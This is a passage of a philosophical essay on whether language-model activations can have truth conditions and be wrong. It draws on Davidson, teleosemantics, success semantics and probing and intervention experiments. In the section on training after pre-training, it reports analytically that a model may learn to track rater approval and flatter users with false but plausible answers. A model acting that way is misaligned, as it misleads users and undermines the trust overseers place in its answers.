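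Burge distinguishes perception from other responses to the environment by looking for perceptual constancies, which are abilities to register the same property under changing stimulation. When an animal backs away from a stone, the stone's image on its eye shrinks, but the animal may still see the stone as the same size. To do this, its visual system has to separate the stone's size from its distance, and sometimes it gets them wrong, as when a small stone nearby looks like a large one far away. The animal's perception is then inaccurate, even if the animal has no concept of accuracy. A plant that grows towards a lamp also responds to its surroundings, but it does not separate a property of the lamp from the light that reaches its leaves.

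Burge's view directly challenges the reasoning behind Davidson's second premise. If Burge is right, a creature can get something wrong without having any concept of error.

However, perceptions as Burge describes them may not be true or false in the strict sense. Olin (2016), in *Burge on Perception and Sensation*, describes their accuracy conditions, which Burge calls veridicality conditions, as roughly "non-propositional analogues of truth-conditions". Davidson could accept that animals have accurate and inaccurate perceptions and still deny that they have true or false thoughts. But he would then be accepting that a state can be wrong about the world without language, and an activation might be wrong in the same way.

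Burge also distinguishes representing something from carrying information about it, so for him, a probe that reads a statement's truth from an activation would not be enough to show representation. A vision network that assigns the same size to a stone at several distances seems a better candidate for perception than a language model. A language model takes tokens as input, so it perceives text if it perceives anything.

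### Which cause is the thought about?

Someone who thinks truth requires a language can accept the evidence about infants and animals and still ask what these creatures get right or wrong. Wynn's infants may have expected two toys, or only a scene with a certain amount of colour. Davidson raised this problem in two essays of 1991, using the example of a cow, and it is the strongest answer his side has. A thought that there is a cow nearby is about cows because cows have typically caused such thoughts. But the light reaching the eye, the pattern on the retina and the distant ancestors of all cows also caused them. If we consider one creature on its own, nothing seems to pick out the cow as the cause that matters.

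Davidson's solution is to add a second creature. Suppose two people respond to the cow, and each notices how the other responds. The causal chains leading to their responses meet at the cow, not at either person's retina, so both people are thinking about the cow. This argument is broader than the one about error, because it would apply to any state with content, not only to beliefs. If it works, a wordless creature on its own has no state with a definite truth condition.

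Ludwig answers that two people's responses have many common causes too. If two people watching the news on television cry out at the same moment, the causes they share include the picture on the screen, the signal that carried it, the studio and the events in the report. Likewise, two people who respond to the cow still share the cow's ancestors as a cause. Adding a second person rules out each person's retina but not these other candidates. If some further fact picks out the cow, such as which cause matters to what the creature does next, that fact may hold for a single creature too.

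The difficulty about content remains, but it may show only that a wordless state's content does not match any one English sentence. Ludwig makes this point with Davidson's own comparison between describing thoughts and measuring temperature. An object has a temperature even though different scales give it different numbers. In the same way, several English sentences might describe a dog's state about equally well. If that is right, an activation could have a truth condition even if nobody can find a single sentence that states it.

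### A chess network and a silent language model

Davidson requires thinkers to use a language, but not to put each thought into words. A person who says nothing all day still has beliefs. So when a language model has read "The city of Paris is in Australia." and has not yet answered, its silence does not rule out that it has a true or false thought.

A chess network raises a different problem because it never uses language. In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson says that computers play chess only in a metaphorical sense. A chess player has to want to win, or at least understand what winning is, and this takes some general idea of rules and games. Yet according to Marcia Cavell's introduction to the same volume, he allowed that a computer might contain representations of information and even of strategies, and denied only that we could interpret the computer as having that information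 or those strategies. So even on his view, a network's activations might represent a chessboard in some sense, though the network would not believe anything about it.

For a language model, the harder question is whether it communicates with anyone about a shared world. In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson considers a computer that answers typed questions in good English. Its answers have meaning, and somebody's thought must lie behind them, but that thought may be the programmer's rather than the computer's. With a language model, it may be that of the many people who wrote the training text. To tell whether the computer itself means anything, an interpreter would have to see how its words depend on things they can both observe.

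The computer would also need the right history. Davidson imagines a man who has never met a dog but has often met "cogs", which look exactly like dogs. When he sees a dog and says "That's a dog", he is wrong, because his word "dog" applies to cogs. Someone who learned the word from dogs would be right to say the same thing. For interpretability, this means that two networks with exactly the same activations could represent different things.

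A model that learns only from text does not seem to meet these conditions. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) contrasts such models with a human infant, who learns a language by interacting with other speakers and with the world they share. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) gives a simple account of what speakers share. A speaker expresses an intended meaning in an utterance, and a listener who shares the speaker's context interprets it. Communication succeeds to the extent that the listener's interpretation matches the intended meaning. The context is everything apart from the utterance, including who is speaking and what they have already said. A collection of texts lacks much of this context.

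Indirect contact with the world, through other people's words, might be enough. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) treats each sentence as a sample from a probability distribution that depends on what everyone in a society has perceived and done. By learning to predict text, a language model would learn indirectly from that experience. But the model learns only p(m), the overall probability of each sentence m, which averages over the experiences behind it. Different sets of experiences could give the same average. If people would have written exactly the same sentences whether they had encountered dogs or cogs, the model could not determine from p(m) which of them the sentences were about.

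Davidson says that a thought about squid or sawdust must "somehow" trace back to examples of them, which might allow for an indirect connection through other people. But he doubts that a computer knows anything about dogs just because someone who knew about them played a role in its history. People can think about places they have never visited, partly because they intend to use a name as others use it. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that language models lack the intentions that meaning requires, and that deference to other speakers cannot make up for this. John-Michael Kuczynski thinks that Davidson's case against Turing fails because only some concepts depend on causal contact with what they are about. The concept of a prime number plausibly does not, so a model with no thoughts about Paris might still have some about the number seven.

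Models that also take images come closer to meeting Davidson's conditions. When a user and a model discuss a photograph of a dog, they both respond to the same picture, and the user can correct the model if it says "cat". The model may also have some grasp of its own mistakes. Fenoglio cites studies in which models could estimate, to some extent, what they knew, although he thinks these studies show only a correlation between the models' reports and their internal states. Davidson admits that it is unclear exactly what kind of history thinking requires, and he treats thoughtfulness as a matter of degree. So his view doesn't settle the question for these models, though it probably excludes a model that has only responded to text.

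If a language model fails Davidson's conditions, neither its activations nor its answers give it anything true or false of its own to say. "Paris is in France" would still be a true sentence of English, but the model would not mean anything by it. Davidson's argument therefore cannot show that a model gains something true or false of its own to say by producing language.

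## What could give a state truth conditions if nobody has put it into words?

Davidson asked what makes a thought be about a cow rather than about the light that reaches the eye, and he thought the answer required a second speaker. Other philosophers have tried to answer the question for a single creature or device by appealing only to causes, history and behaviour, without assuming that anything already has a meaning. If one of their theories is right, a state can have a truth condition that nobody has put into words.

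*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* asks whether an activation's content depends on its relation to the network's inputs, outputs, training examples or other internal states. Each option roughly matches an existing family of theories. Informational theories base a state's content on what reliably accompanies it, and teleosemantics on what selection or training set it up to do. Structural theories base content on the state's relations to other states, and success semantics on the actions it guides.

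### A heater controller that is wrong five times

A hypothetical heater controller has one internal state, which is either on or off, and it keeps the heater off when the state is on. In a trial of 200 rooms, the state is on in 95 warm rooms and in 5 cold rooms where sunlight strikes the sensor. It is off in the other 100 rooms, which are cold and shaded. The theories give different conditions for the state to be true when it is on.

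| Account | A state is true when | Condition for the heater's state | Errors in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | What it reliably indicates is the case | The room is warm or the sensor is sunlit | 0 |
| Teleosemantics | The condition holds under which it lets its user do what selection or training set it up to do | The room is warm | 5 |
| Structural correspondence | Things in the world are related as the matching states are | The room's temperature has the same place among temperatures as the state has among the controller's states | Depends on which correspondence the controller uses |
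| Success semantics | Actions guided by it would succeed | The room is warm | 5 |

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state indicates a condition only if, given the state and normal background conditions, the probability of that condition is one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). In the trial, when the state is on, the probability that the room is warm is 0.95, and the probability that the room is warm or the sensor is sunlit is 1. The state therefore indicates "warm or sunlit", not "warm", and it is never wrong.

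If a candle under the sensor also turned the state on, the condition would become "warm, sunlit or near a candle". The cause of every apparent mistake becomes part of what the state represents. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the resulting contents are disjunctions (claims joined by "or"). Lowering the required probability to 0.9 does not help. The state would then indicate "warm", but it would still indicate "warm or sunlit", and the probabilities would give us no reason to prefer "warm".

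*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a person who puts on glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. Her visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, but at first she reaches left for something on her right. It seems obvious that she misrepresents its position, yet a measure of information cannot show this.

The heater's state has a narrower content if its function determines what it represents. Suppose the manufacturer tried several designs and kept this one because it saved fuel, by keeping the heater off in warm rooms, without leaving people cold. In the five sunlit rooms, keeping the heater off left people cold without any benefit, so those rooms don't help explain why the manufacturer kept the design. The state therefore represents the room as warm, and it is false in those five rooms.

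Function leaves room for error because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pineal gland, which has the function of secreting melatonin even if it is too damaged to do so.

Dretske combined the two ideas and proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. But if the manufacturer also tested the controller in sunny rooms, the state never indicated warmth by his strict definition, so it could not have been selected for indicating warmth. Ruth Millikan avoids this difficulty by starting from whatever uses the representation, which she calls its consumer. In the controller, the consumer is the switch that turns the heater off. On her account, the content is the condition that has let the consumer do its job in the past, even if the state and the condition did not always occur together.

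### Where functions come from

The heater's function may come from the intentions of its manufacturer, who wanted warm rooms. If so, the state's content would depend on minds that already represent things, and the theory could not explain how representation first arises. Most defenders of teleosemantics therefore hold that a thing's function depends on its history of selection.

Function is hard to define exactly. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that X has the function Z if Z is a result of X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. He later accepted a counterexample in which a man's grip on a pole lets electricity run through him, and the current stops him from letting go. His grip meets both conditions, but conducting electricity is not its function. Wright concluded that the effect must also be beneficial in some way, and others require a process of selection.

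A neural network has no evolutionary history, but Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that learning can also give a system functions. According to Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Shea allows functions to come from natural selection, from whatever helps an individual survive, or from learning by feedback. In each case, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped create or maintain the behaviour. A controller that changed its own settings after every complaint about the cold could acquire a function this way, even if nobody had decided what its internal states should stand for.

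Training usually adjusts a single network, whereas natural selection works on a population. Justin Garson has argued that keeping some things and discarding others can count as selection even if nothing gets copied. Goldstein and Levinstein apply similar reasoning to language models. On their account, a configuration of a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) gets its function from its part in reducing prediction error.

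Theories of this kind are controversial, according to Godfrey-Smith (1998) in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, because they make what a creature thinks now depend on its past. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact duplicate of a human being. The duplicate, Swampman, would behave as a person does, but its internal states would have no history of selection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains that Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they could acquire it once Swampman began to learn from feedback. A network whose random starting weights happened to match a trained model's would be in the same position, but an ordinary copy of a trained model would not, because training explains why the copied weights have the values they do.

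### Warm rooms and warm sensors

Even when we know the history, a state's function may not determine a single truth condition. Dretske's example is a kind of ocean bacterium with tiny internal magnets that guide it down towards sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacteria up to water that kills them. The magnets then seem to misrepresent where the safe sediment is, but we could equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they do correctly. The heater's state has the same problem. The sensor itself was warm in all 100 rooms, so if the state's function is to indicate the sensor's temperature, it was never wrong.

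Dretske once replied that a creature has definite contents only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. A controller that learned to use a second thermometer, and then the residents' complaints, would be following the room's temperature through signals that no fixed list could cover. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete at death, when learning stops. Dretske later stopped treating the ability to keep learning as a condition for having content at all.

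Shea asks instead which property explains why a behaviour persisted. Frogs snap at small black flying things, and the habit persisted because those things were usually flies, or at least food. So a frog fails when it catches a small black thing it cannot eat. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer kept the controller because of how it dealt with warm rooms rather than warm sensors.

Others who appeal to function disagree about such cases. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Karen Neander holds that the matching state in a toad represents a small, dark, moving object. On that view, a toad that snaps at a rolling pellet has seen it correctly but wasted its effort. So functions rule out "warm or sunlit", but they don't settle whether a state represents its immediate trigger or the more distant thing that made responding to the trigger worthwhile.

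*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports that Fodor made a similar complaint about functions, but it still applies ideas from teleosemantics to predication in AI systems. Predication is saying that something has a property. An account of it would help with the earlier problem that features for *Paris* and *Australia* do not by themselves amount to the claim that Paris is in Australia.

### Relations among states

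Now suppose the controller stores the number 40 when the room is at 16 degrees, 50 at 18 and 60 at 20. Equal gaps between the numbers match equal gaps between the temperatures, so the numbers preserve a pattern of relations in the world. If the controller stores 60 in a sunlit room that is really at 16 degrees, its reading is four degrees too high. The state therefore has an accuracy condition, which it can meet more or less closely, as a map can.

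Rats may have states of this kind. Williams describes place cells, brain cells that respond when an animal is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected, and in several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

But structural correspondences are easy to find. The numbers 40, 50 and 60 also match the ages of any three houses built ten years apart. Williams gives the example of patterns in a frog's brain that happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. Most structural theorists therefore add that the system must use the correspondence, and that using it must explain the system's success. Structure alone then does not solve the disjunction problem, because picking out the right correspondence also requires function or success.

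The same weakness affects a well-known claim about large networks. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that different models come to arrange their activations similarly because they all approximate the same underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* objects that similar arrangements do not settle what the activations represent. It also cites a 2026 result by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that accidental correlations become more common as models grow. When they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

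### Actions that succeed

According to success semantics, which goes back to the British philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, a state's truth condition is the condition under which the actions it guides would succeed. Keeping the heater off satisfies the residents' wish for comfort without wasted fuel only if the room is warm, so the state is true in the 95 warm rooms and false in the five sunlit ones. The theory also explains the error of the person with the distorting glasses, since her reach would have succeeded if the object had been on her left.

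Success semantics defines content by what would happen now, so it does not need a history of selection, and Swampman's states could have content straight away. However, actions can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the state. If the heater's valve sticks open, turning the heater off fails even in a warm room, but the state doesn't mean "the room is warm and the valve works". We could count only cases in which the other parts work properly, but then we would need to say what each part is supposed to do, which means relying on functions again.

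The theory also needs a goal, and in this example the goal belongs to the residents. The theory is hard to apply to a language model that only outputs text, because the model's goals are unclear. A model that writes and runs code is an easier case. If an internal state leads it to submit a program that sorts lists, and the submission succeeds only if the program sorts every list correctly, then that requirement is at least a candidate for the state's truth condition.

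### What does next-token prediction select for?

Language models get most of their training in a stage called pre-training, where they learn to predict text. The usual penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Training changes the weights to make that token more probable.

Suppose a model has read "The city of Paris is in" and gives "France" a probability of 0.9 and "Australia" 0.01. If the passage continues with "France", the penalty is about 0.11. If it continues with "Australia", the penalty is about 4.6, even though the model was right about Paris. If 90 of 100 such passages continued with "France" and 10 with "Australia", the model would do best by matching those frequencies, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, wherever Paris actually is.

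Williams concludes that pre-training gives a model the task of producing probable text, not true text. He imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" then gives a false answer, though "Warsaw" is as good a prediction of what people write as it was before. If the internal state that produces the answer has the function of helping to predict text, it may represent only that text like this continues with "Warsaw", which is still true.

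A frog responds to a black dot, but food, which is more distant than the dot, kept the habit going. A language model, by contrast, responds to text, and in pre-training more text keeps its habits going. Someone who agrees with Shea that frogs represent food therefore has a reason to say that a model with only this training represents what people write.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports that Patrick Butlin raised a similar doubt in 2021, since predicting a missing word seems to be a task entirely within language. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can be about the world even if nobody interprets them. They take two conditions for this from teleosemantics. As *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* describes them, a state must map onto something in the world, and its function must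 involve the world. The same paper says that Coelho Mollo and Millière have some sympathy with the doubt about pre-training, but think certain prompts can set a standard of correctness beyond predicting the next token. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that the connection that matters is to things in the world, but argues that they have not solved the problem.

### Tracking truth in order to predict

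A network trained to predict text could still contain parts with other functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, although natural selection favoured it because it helped animals survive and reproduce. Similarly, part of a network might keep track of which statements are true because this helps the network predict what comes next.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a language model might internally mark sentences as true or false and use the marks to work out what to output. They are answering the argument, which they find in *Talking About Large Language Models*, that a basic language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. In their view, we can't infer how a system achieves its goal from the goal alone. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, yet humans track the truth, at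 least in some areas and some of the time. Herrmann and Levinstein claim only that internal marks of truth are a live hypothesis, and they accept that language models may turn out to have none.

Tracking a hidden fact can improve prediction, as when someone secretly picks one of two coins and keeps tossing it. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and each is equally likely to be picked. After a single head, the probability that it is the first coin is 0.9. The probability of another head is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is a much better prediction than 0.5. There are over a million possible series of 20 tosses, so a predictor needs far less memory to keep one number, the probability that the first coin is in use, than to memorise the right answer for each series.

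Language models seem to do something like this. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes tests on six open models with sequences from hidden Markov models, which are sources that move between hidden states and produce symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. The experimenters chose 40 sources that the language models predicted nearly as well as possible. They could use the language models' activations to recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states, and they found that this information affected the models' predictions.

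This supports the first half of Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothesis, that predicting symbols can lead a network to track what produces them. It is weaker evidence about truth, because the hidden state directly determines how probable each symbol is, whereas sentences about Paris come from writers, and what they write depends on what they believe and want to say. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, makes a similar point about the network that plays Othello. The moves completely determine the state of the board, so we should expect a weaker result where the sequence leaves out the facts that matter.

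Facts could still help a model predict text by writers who get them wrong. Williams suggests that a model imitating someone with poor geography might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answers away from the truth. Storing each fact once, along with how different people depart from it, might take less space than storing a separate list for every kind of writer. But a model could start from common opinion instead, which would predict text better wherever most people are wrong. Experiments are needed to determine whether the signals that researchers find follow truth or something that usually accompanies it.

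### What changes after pre-training?

In pre-training, a false sentence counts against a model only if it is also unlikely. Developers usually train the model further before releasing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its scores guide the model's training. Williams thinks this can give a model the task of answering truthfully. The raters may have instructions to favour honest and helpful answers, so an answer can be rated lower because it is false.

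Reynolds points out that a model can also track facts about what raters approve of. A model that flatters its users may be tracking approval accurately while its answers get worse. Suppose that raters approve 95 true answers and 5 false ones that sound right, and that, as with the heater, some internal state is on in all 100 cases. The sunlit rooms gave the manufacturer no reason to keep the controller, but the five false answers each earned as much reward as a true one. On a strict reading of the training history, the state's function is therefore to track approval, and it is correct in all 100 cases, including the five where the answer is false.

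Williams could answer that the raters approved the 95 answers because they were true and approved the other five by mistake, so truth explains most of what training reinforced. This is plausible where raters can check the facts, but where they can't, training reinforces a false answer that sounds right as much as a true one.

Some training replaces approval with an automatic check, such as a test of whether a program runs correctly or a proof is valid. A persuasive but invalid proof then gets no reward unless the checker is faulty. This gives us better reason than approval does to say that some of the model's states have the function of tracking whether a proof is valid. Such training does not by itself give states about Paris the function of tracking facts about Paris.

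Further training could also change the function of a state that pre-training produced. Some philosophers hold that recent selection determines a thing's present function. On this view, a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. Similarly, a state that first helped to predict text could acquire the function of tracking truth if later training kept it because it led to true answers. The argument would not apply if later training left the state unchanged for some other reason.

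### Can structure learned from text reach the world?

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment about an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. The octopus learns to send plausible replies by listening to the islanders' messages, but it has never encountered a coconut and so cannot connect the word with one. Bender and Koller think a language model trained only on text is in the same position. Some researchers have replied that the arrangement of a model's activations matches the arrangement of things in the world, even if the model has never encountered those things.

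Williams reviews the evidence for such matches. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that words for similar colours tend to produce similar activations in language models, although the match was modest. Gurnee and Tegmark could read the locations of places and the dates of events from a model's activations. But texts about turquoise also resemble texts about blue, so the model may be using a match with patterns of words, and the match with the colours themselves would then be a side effect. As Williams argues, we need to know which match the model uses.

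One requirement is that the relations among activations affect what the model does. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found evidence of this when they extracted the numbers a model added to its activation while answering "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital. Adding the same numbers while the model was processing "China" pushed it towards "Beijing". The method had no effect in 37% of cases. Even when it works, it shows only that the model uses a relation between two activations, which could match the relation between countries and their capitals or the one between words that often appear together.

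Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish how well a model's activations fit the real capitals from how well they fit patterns of words. The two can differ for Australia, because Sydney may appear with the country's name more often than Canberra does. An experimenter could shift the activations to improve one fit or the other, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Performance should mean assigning high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow if the model has only been pre-trained, and answering truthfully if later training favoured true answers.

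Chen and colleagues carried out part of such an experiment in 2023. They shifted two models' activations away from the values that matched a city's real coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the country the city was in. Shifting the activations towards those values helped only slightly. Williams notes that the models had only been through pre-training, so the test should have measured how well they predicted text instead of whether their answers were correct. The experiment also did not test the rival explanation based on word patterns. These results therefore do not show that structure learned from text represents the world, though it could in principle.

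### Being wrong with no way to find out

If a model's state represents Warsaw as Poland's capital, that state will become false if the capital moves, and a model without access to news cannot detect the change. Reynolds argues that having content is separate from being able to correct new errors. He distinguishes derivative answerability, in which people's past corrections shape a model through its training text, from live answerability, in which a new discrepancy can still affect what the system produces.

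Derivative answerability requires more than a causal link to the world. Writers of propaganda also correct one another, but they may do so to keep to the party line rather than to get the facts right, and a model trained on their work inherits those corrections. Automatically checking answers during training gives a model better corrections, but it does not help with facts that change after training ends.

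To correct its answer about Poland, a system would need to receive news of the move, register that it conflicts with "Warsaw", and change its answer as a result. The news would have to come from a source that does not just repeat the old mistake, and be specific enough to show what is wrong. A search tool can make this possible for one conversation, although the model itself does not change.

Reynolds's distinction explains why we should trust some true answers less than others, but it does not make truth conditions depend on correction. He compares two uses of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", one based on a laboratory measurement and one that a model produces because such numbers are common in reports. Both are true under the same condition, although only the measured figure depends on the sample. The same should hold for internal states. To say that a model cannot correct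 its error about Warsaw, we must already accept that it has made one. Not everyone accepts that it has. Reynolds notes that Ruyant (2026) takes such systems to represent appropriate uses of language and not the world.

### Do these theories assume what they should explain?

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) raises a more general objection. It asks how a physical system first comes to have any representations, and argues that the main theories start from a system that already has them. Natural selection does not assume representation, but teleosemantics applies only to states that other parts of the system already use in the right way, and Wu thinks this use is part of what needs explaining. Dretske's account has a similar problem, because a creature can learn to use an indicator only if it is already organised in a way that lets it do so.

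Wu worries that a network might have only statistical encodings, states that capture patterns in its training data, however complex. If so, applying a theory of content to these states would assume that they had become representations. Wu does not claim that these theories are false, or that they fail to explain the content of states that already represent.

The heater example suggests that the assumption is not always circular. The heater's switch uses the internal state only in the sense that the state causes the switch to move. We can describe that without mentioning content, and then add the history that explains why the manufacturer kept this design. Wu would probably reply that the switch responds only to whether the state is on, not to what it is about. But the activations in a rat's brain also affect other cells only through their physical properties. If responding to content means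 more than having physical effects that fit the content because of past success, Wu needs to explain what else it involves without ruling out brains.

Wu also requires that a system's own organisation detect when a representation is wrong, so that error is more than a mismatch an observer notices. The controller never detects its five mistakes, so its state would not qualify. Teleosemantics can account for error without an observer, since a damaged pineal gland is failing to do its job even if neither the body nor a doctor detects the failure.

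## How can one test whether an activation represents something and can get it wrong?

We could work out what the heater's state represents because we knew how the controller worked and why the manufacturer kept it. Nobody assigned meanings to the thousands of numbers a trained network computes, so researchers have to find out by experiment what, if anything, they represent. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property of the network's inputs: the activations carry information about the property, the network uses that information to do its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Philosophers of cognitive science widely accept conditions like these, though Harding does not offer them as a complete theory of representation.

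Her tests divide the network at the activation. The earlier layers produce the activation, and the rest of the network, called the downstream system, turns it into an output.

### Reading truth from activations

To test for information about truth, an experimenter runs many statements with known truth values through the network and records the activation over each full stop. The experimenter then trains a probe to estimate from an activation how likely the statement is to be true. A linear probe uses the formula

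P(true | *h*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*w* · (*h* − *μ*)</sup>)

Here *h* is the activation and *μ* is the average activation in the training data, so *h* − *μ* is the centred activation. *w* is the list of the probe's weights, one for each number in the activation. To find *w* · (*h* − *μ*), we multiply each centred number by its weight and add up the results. The rest of the formula is the logistic function, which turns this total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5, 3 gives 0.95 and −3 gives 0.05.

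Training adjusts these weights to lower the same −ln *p* penalty as in pre-training, where *p* is now the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The network's own weights don't change. The experimenter then tests the probe on new statements.

A low penalty on new statements sets a minimum for how much information the activations carry about truth. If half of the statements are true, our uncertainty about each one is one bit before we look at an activation. If the probe's average penalty is 0.2 bits, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.2 bits on average, so the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a statement is true. A high penalty doesn't show that the activations lack this information, because a better probe might have a lower one.

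However, a powerful probe might succeed by learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Activations preserve most of what was in the input, so a large probe could recover the words "Paris" and "Australia" and learn from the labels which cities are in which countries. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. As Harding explains, the experimenter gives each type of input a random label and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. If the real task is to identify parts of speech, every "waltz" might get the label "preposition" and every "river" the label "verb". A probe can learn these random labels only by memorising them, so if it learns them well, it may have memorised the real labels too. If it fails on the random labels but succeeds on the real ones, the activations probably already separate nouns from verbs.

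Passing a control task does not show which property the probe has found. If all the true statements in the data also sound plausible, a probe that detects plausibility will pass. Passing also does not show that the network uses the information. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give the example of tracks in the snow, from which we can learn about the local wildlife although the snow knows nothing about it.

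### Removing and correcting the information

To test whether a network uses the information in an activation, an experimenter removes that information, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. To test whether the activation misrepresents the input, the experimenter takes an input the network got wrong, changes the activation to carry the correct label, and checks whether the output improves.

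In an invented example, a network judges whether statements about cities are true, and its activation at the full stop consists of two centred numbers. The first is usually positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The second depends on whether the statement is in English or French, and it determines the language of the answer. A probe with weights of 2 and 0 uses only the first number to predict whether a statement is true. For simplicity, the downstream system uses the same formula as the probe to set its probability of answering "true".

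| Statement | Change to the activation | First number | Probability of answering "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | None | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| "Paris is in France." | Information about truth removed | 0 | 0.50 |
| "Nairobi is in Tanzania." | None | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| "Nairobi is in Tanzania." | Corrected to "false" | −1.5 | 0.05 |

When the experimenter removes the information about "Paris is in France", the network can only guess, so it must have been using that information. Harding requires the output to get worse in a way that fits the property. If the network had started answering in French, the experimenter would have disturbed the second number as well. She discusses a model that must choose a verb after "the man with the children". Suppose it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural changes both probabilities to 50%, the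 model was probably using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the output may be worse, but the verb still agrees with "man".

Nairobi is in Kenya, so the network's answer about Tanzania was wrong. Correcting the first number lowers the probability of "true" from 0.83 to 0.05, which suggests that the activation had misrepresented the statement as true. But the correction would also have improved the answer if the first number had been 0 and the network had merely guessed "true". Harding distinguishes misrepresentation from a case where the activations carry no information about the property. Even when the activations do carry such information, a single one can favour neither label. The experimenter should therefore also check that the activation favoured the wrong label before the correction, as it did here.

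Harding describes how to apply the test to a language model that judges whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose the model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, changing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should raise the probability that the model answers "grammatical".

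In real networks, nobody knows what formula the downstream system uses. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the ways that system might read the activation. A change removes information about truth only if it makes every plausible and successful truth probe less certain while leaving the readings of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. No experiment can check every probe or every property, so the evidence is always a matter of degree.

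Existing methods meet these standards only roughly. In one, iterative null space projection, the experimenter trains a linear probe, removes the part of the activation that it uses, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats this until linear probes can no longer predict the property. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a non-linear probe could still recover the property afterwards. A network might be able to recover it too, so the output could stay the same even if the network uses the information. Later layers may also compensate for the loss. If the output gets worse, the method may have removed something else the network needed. Harding suggests an alternative in which the experimenter gradually adjusts the activation towards the desired label, with a penalty for changing the outputs of probes for other properties.

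Another common method is to replace the activation with one from a different input, such as "Nairobi is in Kenya." Harding objects that this shows only what the network would have done if it had represented the original statement the way it represented the other one. The replacement representation may also be wrong, or may differ from the original in other ways that affect the answer.

Even a perfect intervention would leave more than one interpretation open. Suppose the first number in the example measures how plausible a statement sounds, and the network uses plausibility as a proxy for truth. Nairobi is close to Tanzania, so 0.8 may be accurate as a measure of plausibility, even though lowering it would correct the answer. To rule this out, the experimenter has to change the output of truth probes without changing the output of plausibility probes. If this is impossible, Harding accepts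 that there may be no fact about which property the activation represents.

The first number might also represent only the word the network is about to produce. Researchers can check this by telling the network to answer "yes" if a statement is false and "no" if it is true. If pushing the activation towards "false" then makes "yes" more likely, the activation is not tied to one word.

The tests also depend on how we score the output. Harding assumes a task and a way of telling better outputs from worse ones. The answer about Nairobi is a mistake if the task is to give true answers, but it may be a success if the task is to predict what a confused pupil wrote. In that case, correcting the activation would make the output worse. We therefore still need a theory of content to establish which task determines what the state represents.

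### A network that compares pairs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives a more detailed account of how an internal state could cause a mistake. Its main example is hierarchical equality, a test psychologists have used with children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within each pair is the same. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

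A simple algorithm for this task has three steps:

1. Check whether the first two objects are the same.
2. Check whether the last two objects are the same.
3. Answer "yes" if the two checks gave the same result, and "no" otherwise.

The paper describes a small hand-built network that follows these steps. Each object enters the network as a number. For the first pair, one unit subtracts the second number from the first, another does the reverse, and both replace a negative result with zero. If the numbers are 3 and 3, the units give 0 and 0, and if they are 3 and 5, the units give 0 and 2. The two results are equal only when the objects are the same, so together the units can represent whether the pair matches. Two more units do the same for the second pair.

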